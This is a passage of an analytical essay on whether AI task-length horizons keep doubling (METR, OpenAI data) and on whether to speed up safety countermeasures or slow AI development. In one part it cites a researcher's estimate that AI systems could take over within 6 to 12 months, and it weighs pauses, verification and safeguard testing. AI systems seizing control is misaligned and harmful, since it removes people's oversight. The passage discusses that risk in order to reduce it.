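METR's estimate of the doubling time seems more reliable than its estimates of the time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, while some errors could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But even a 10 percent change in the doubling time, in either direction, makes a big difference over three years. The horizons would grow by a factor of about 290 if they doubled every 4.4 months and 1,024 if they doubled every 3.6 months.

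Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always increase difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026) finds that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI (*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten.

A more basic objection is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons. On OpenAI's tasks, the length of task that models could complete with 80 percent success grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts.

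OpenAI's figures support the first part of this argument better than the second. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents completed an estimated 46 percent of research tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23 percent in March. That puts their 50 percent horizon at no more than a few hours, well below METR's results for the best models. But they also completed 35 percent of tasks of four to eight hours in October, a higher rate than they had reached in March on tasks half as long. This suggests that, at these lower success rates, the length of task they could complete doubled in less than seven months. Even if it doubled only every seven months, it would grow about 35 times during the three-year project.

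### Shortening the ladder or slowing development

One response is to move countermeasures through the stages faster. The best reason is that the dangers may arrive before the evidence is complete. Karnofsky (2025) argues in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* that AI no longer has stable, well-understood limits, so serious risks could appear quickly. Waiting until researchers understand them thoroughly could let the risk of catastrophe grow too high.

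The best reason against raising a countermeasure's rating quickly is that some evidence takes time to collect. The encryption scheme SIKE went unbroken for more than four years in a public competition, so a one-year competition would have passed it. A company that trusts an inadequately tested safeguard may also release a model it would otherwise have held back.

The other response is to slow the development of more capable models, which would give every countermeasure more time, including those whose development can't be sped up. According to *Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better. He thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) says that fears of a disaster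 that soon are an outlier even among people who worry about such risks, but the case for more time doesn't depend on his estimate.

The strongest argument against slowing down, which Anthropic gave for dropping its pledge, is that a developer who stops alone may let less careful ones take the lead. A joint slowdown would avoid this, but rivals would want proof that everyone was keeping to it. The chip-based tools that could provide it are still at the research stage, so for now a slowdown would have to rely on inspectors, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

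Cutting the three-year path to one year would leave three doublings of task length, and so would stretching the doubling time from four months to twelve. Companies can safely save time by shortening a safeguard's wait for money or approval, or by testing it in the background on live traffic, as Anthropic did for a month, but they can't save much time on open attack. Combining the two approaches would require a smaller change in each. If the path took 18 months and the doubling time were eight months, task length would grow less than fivefold before the safeguard was in wide use.
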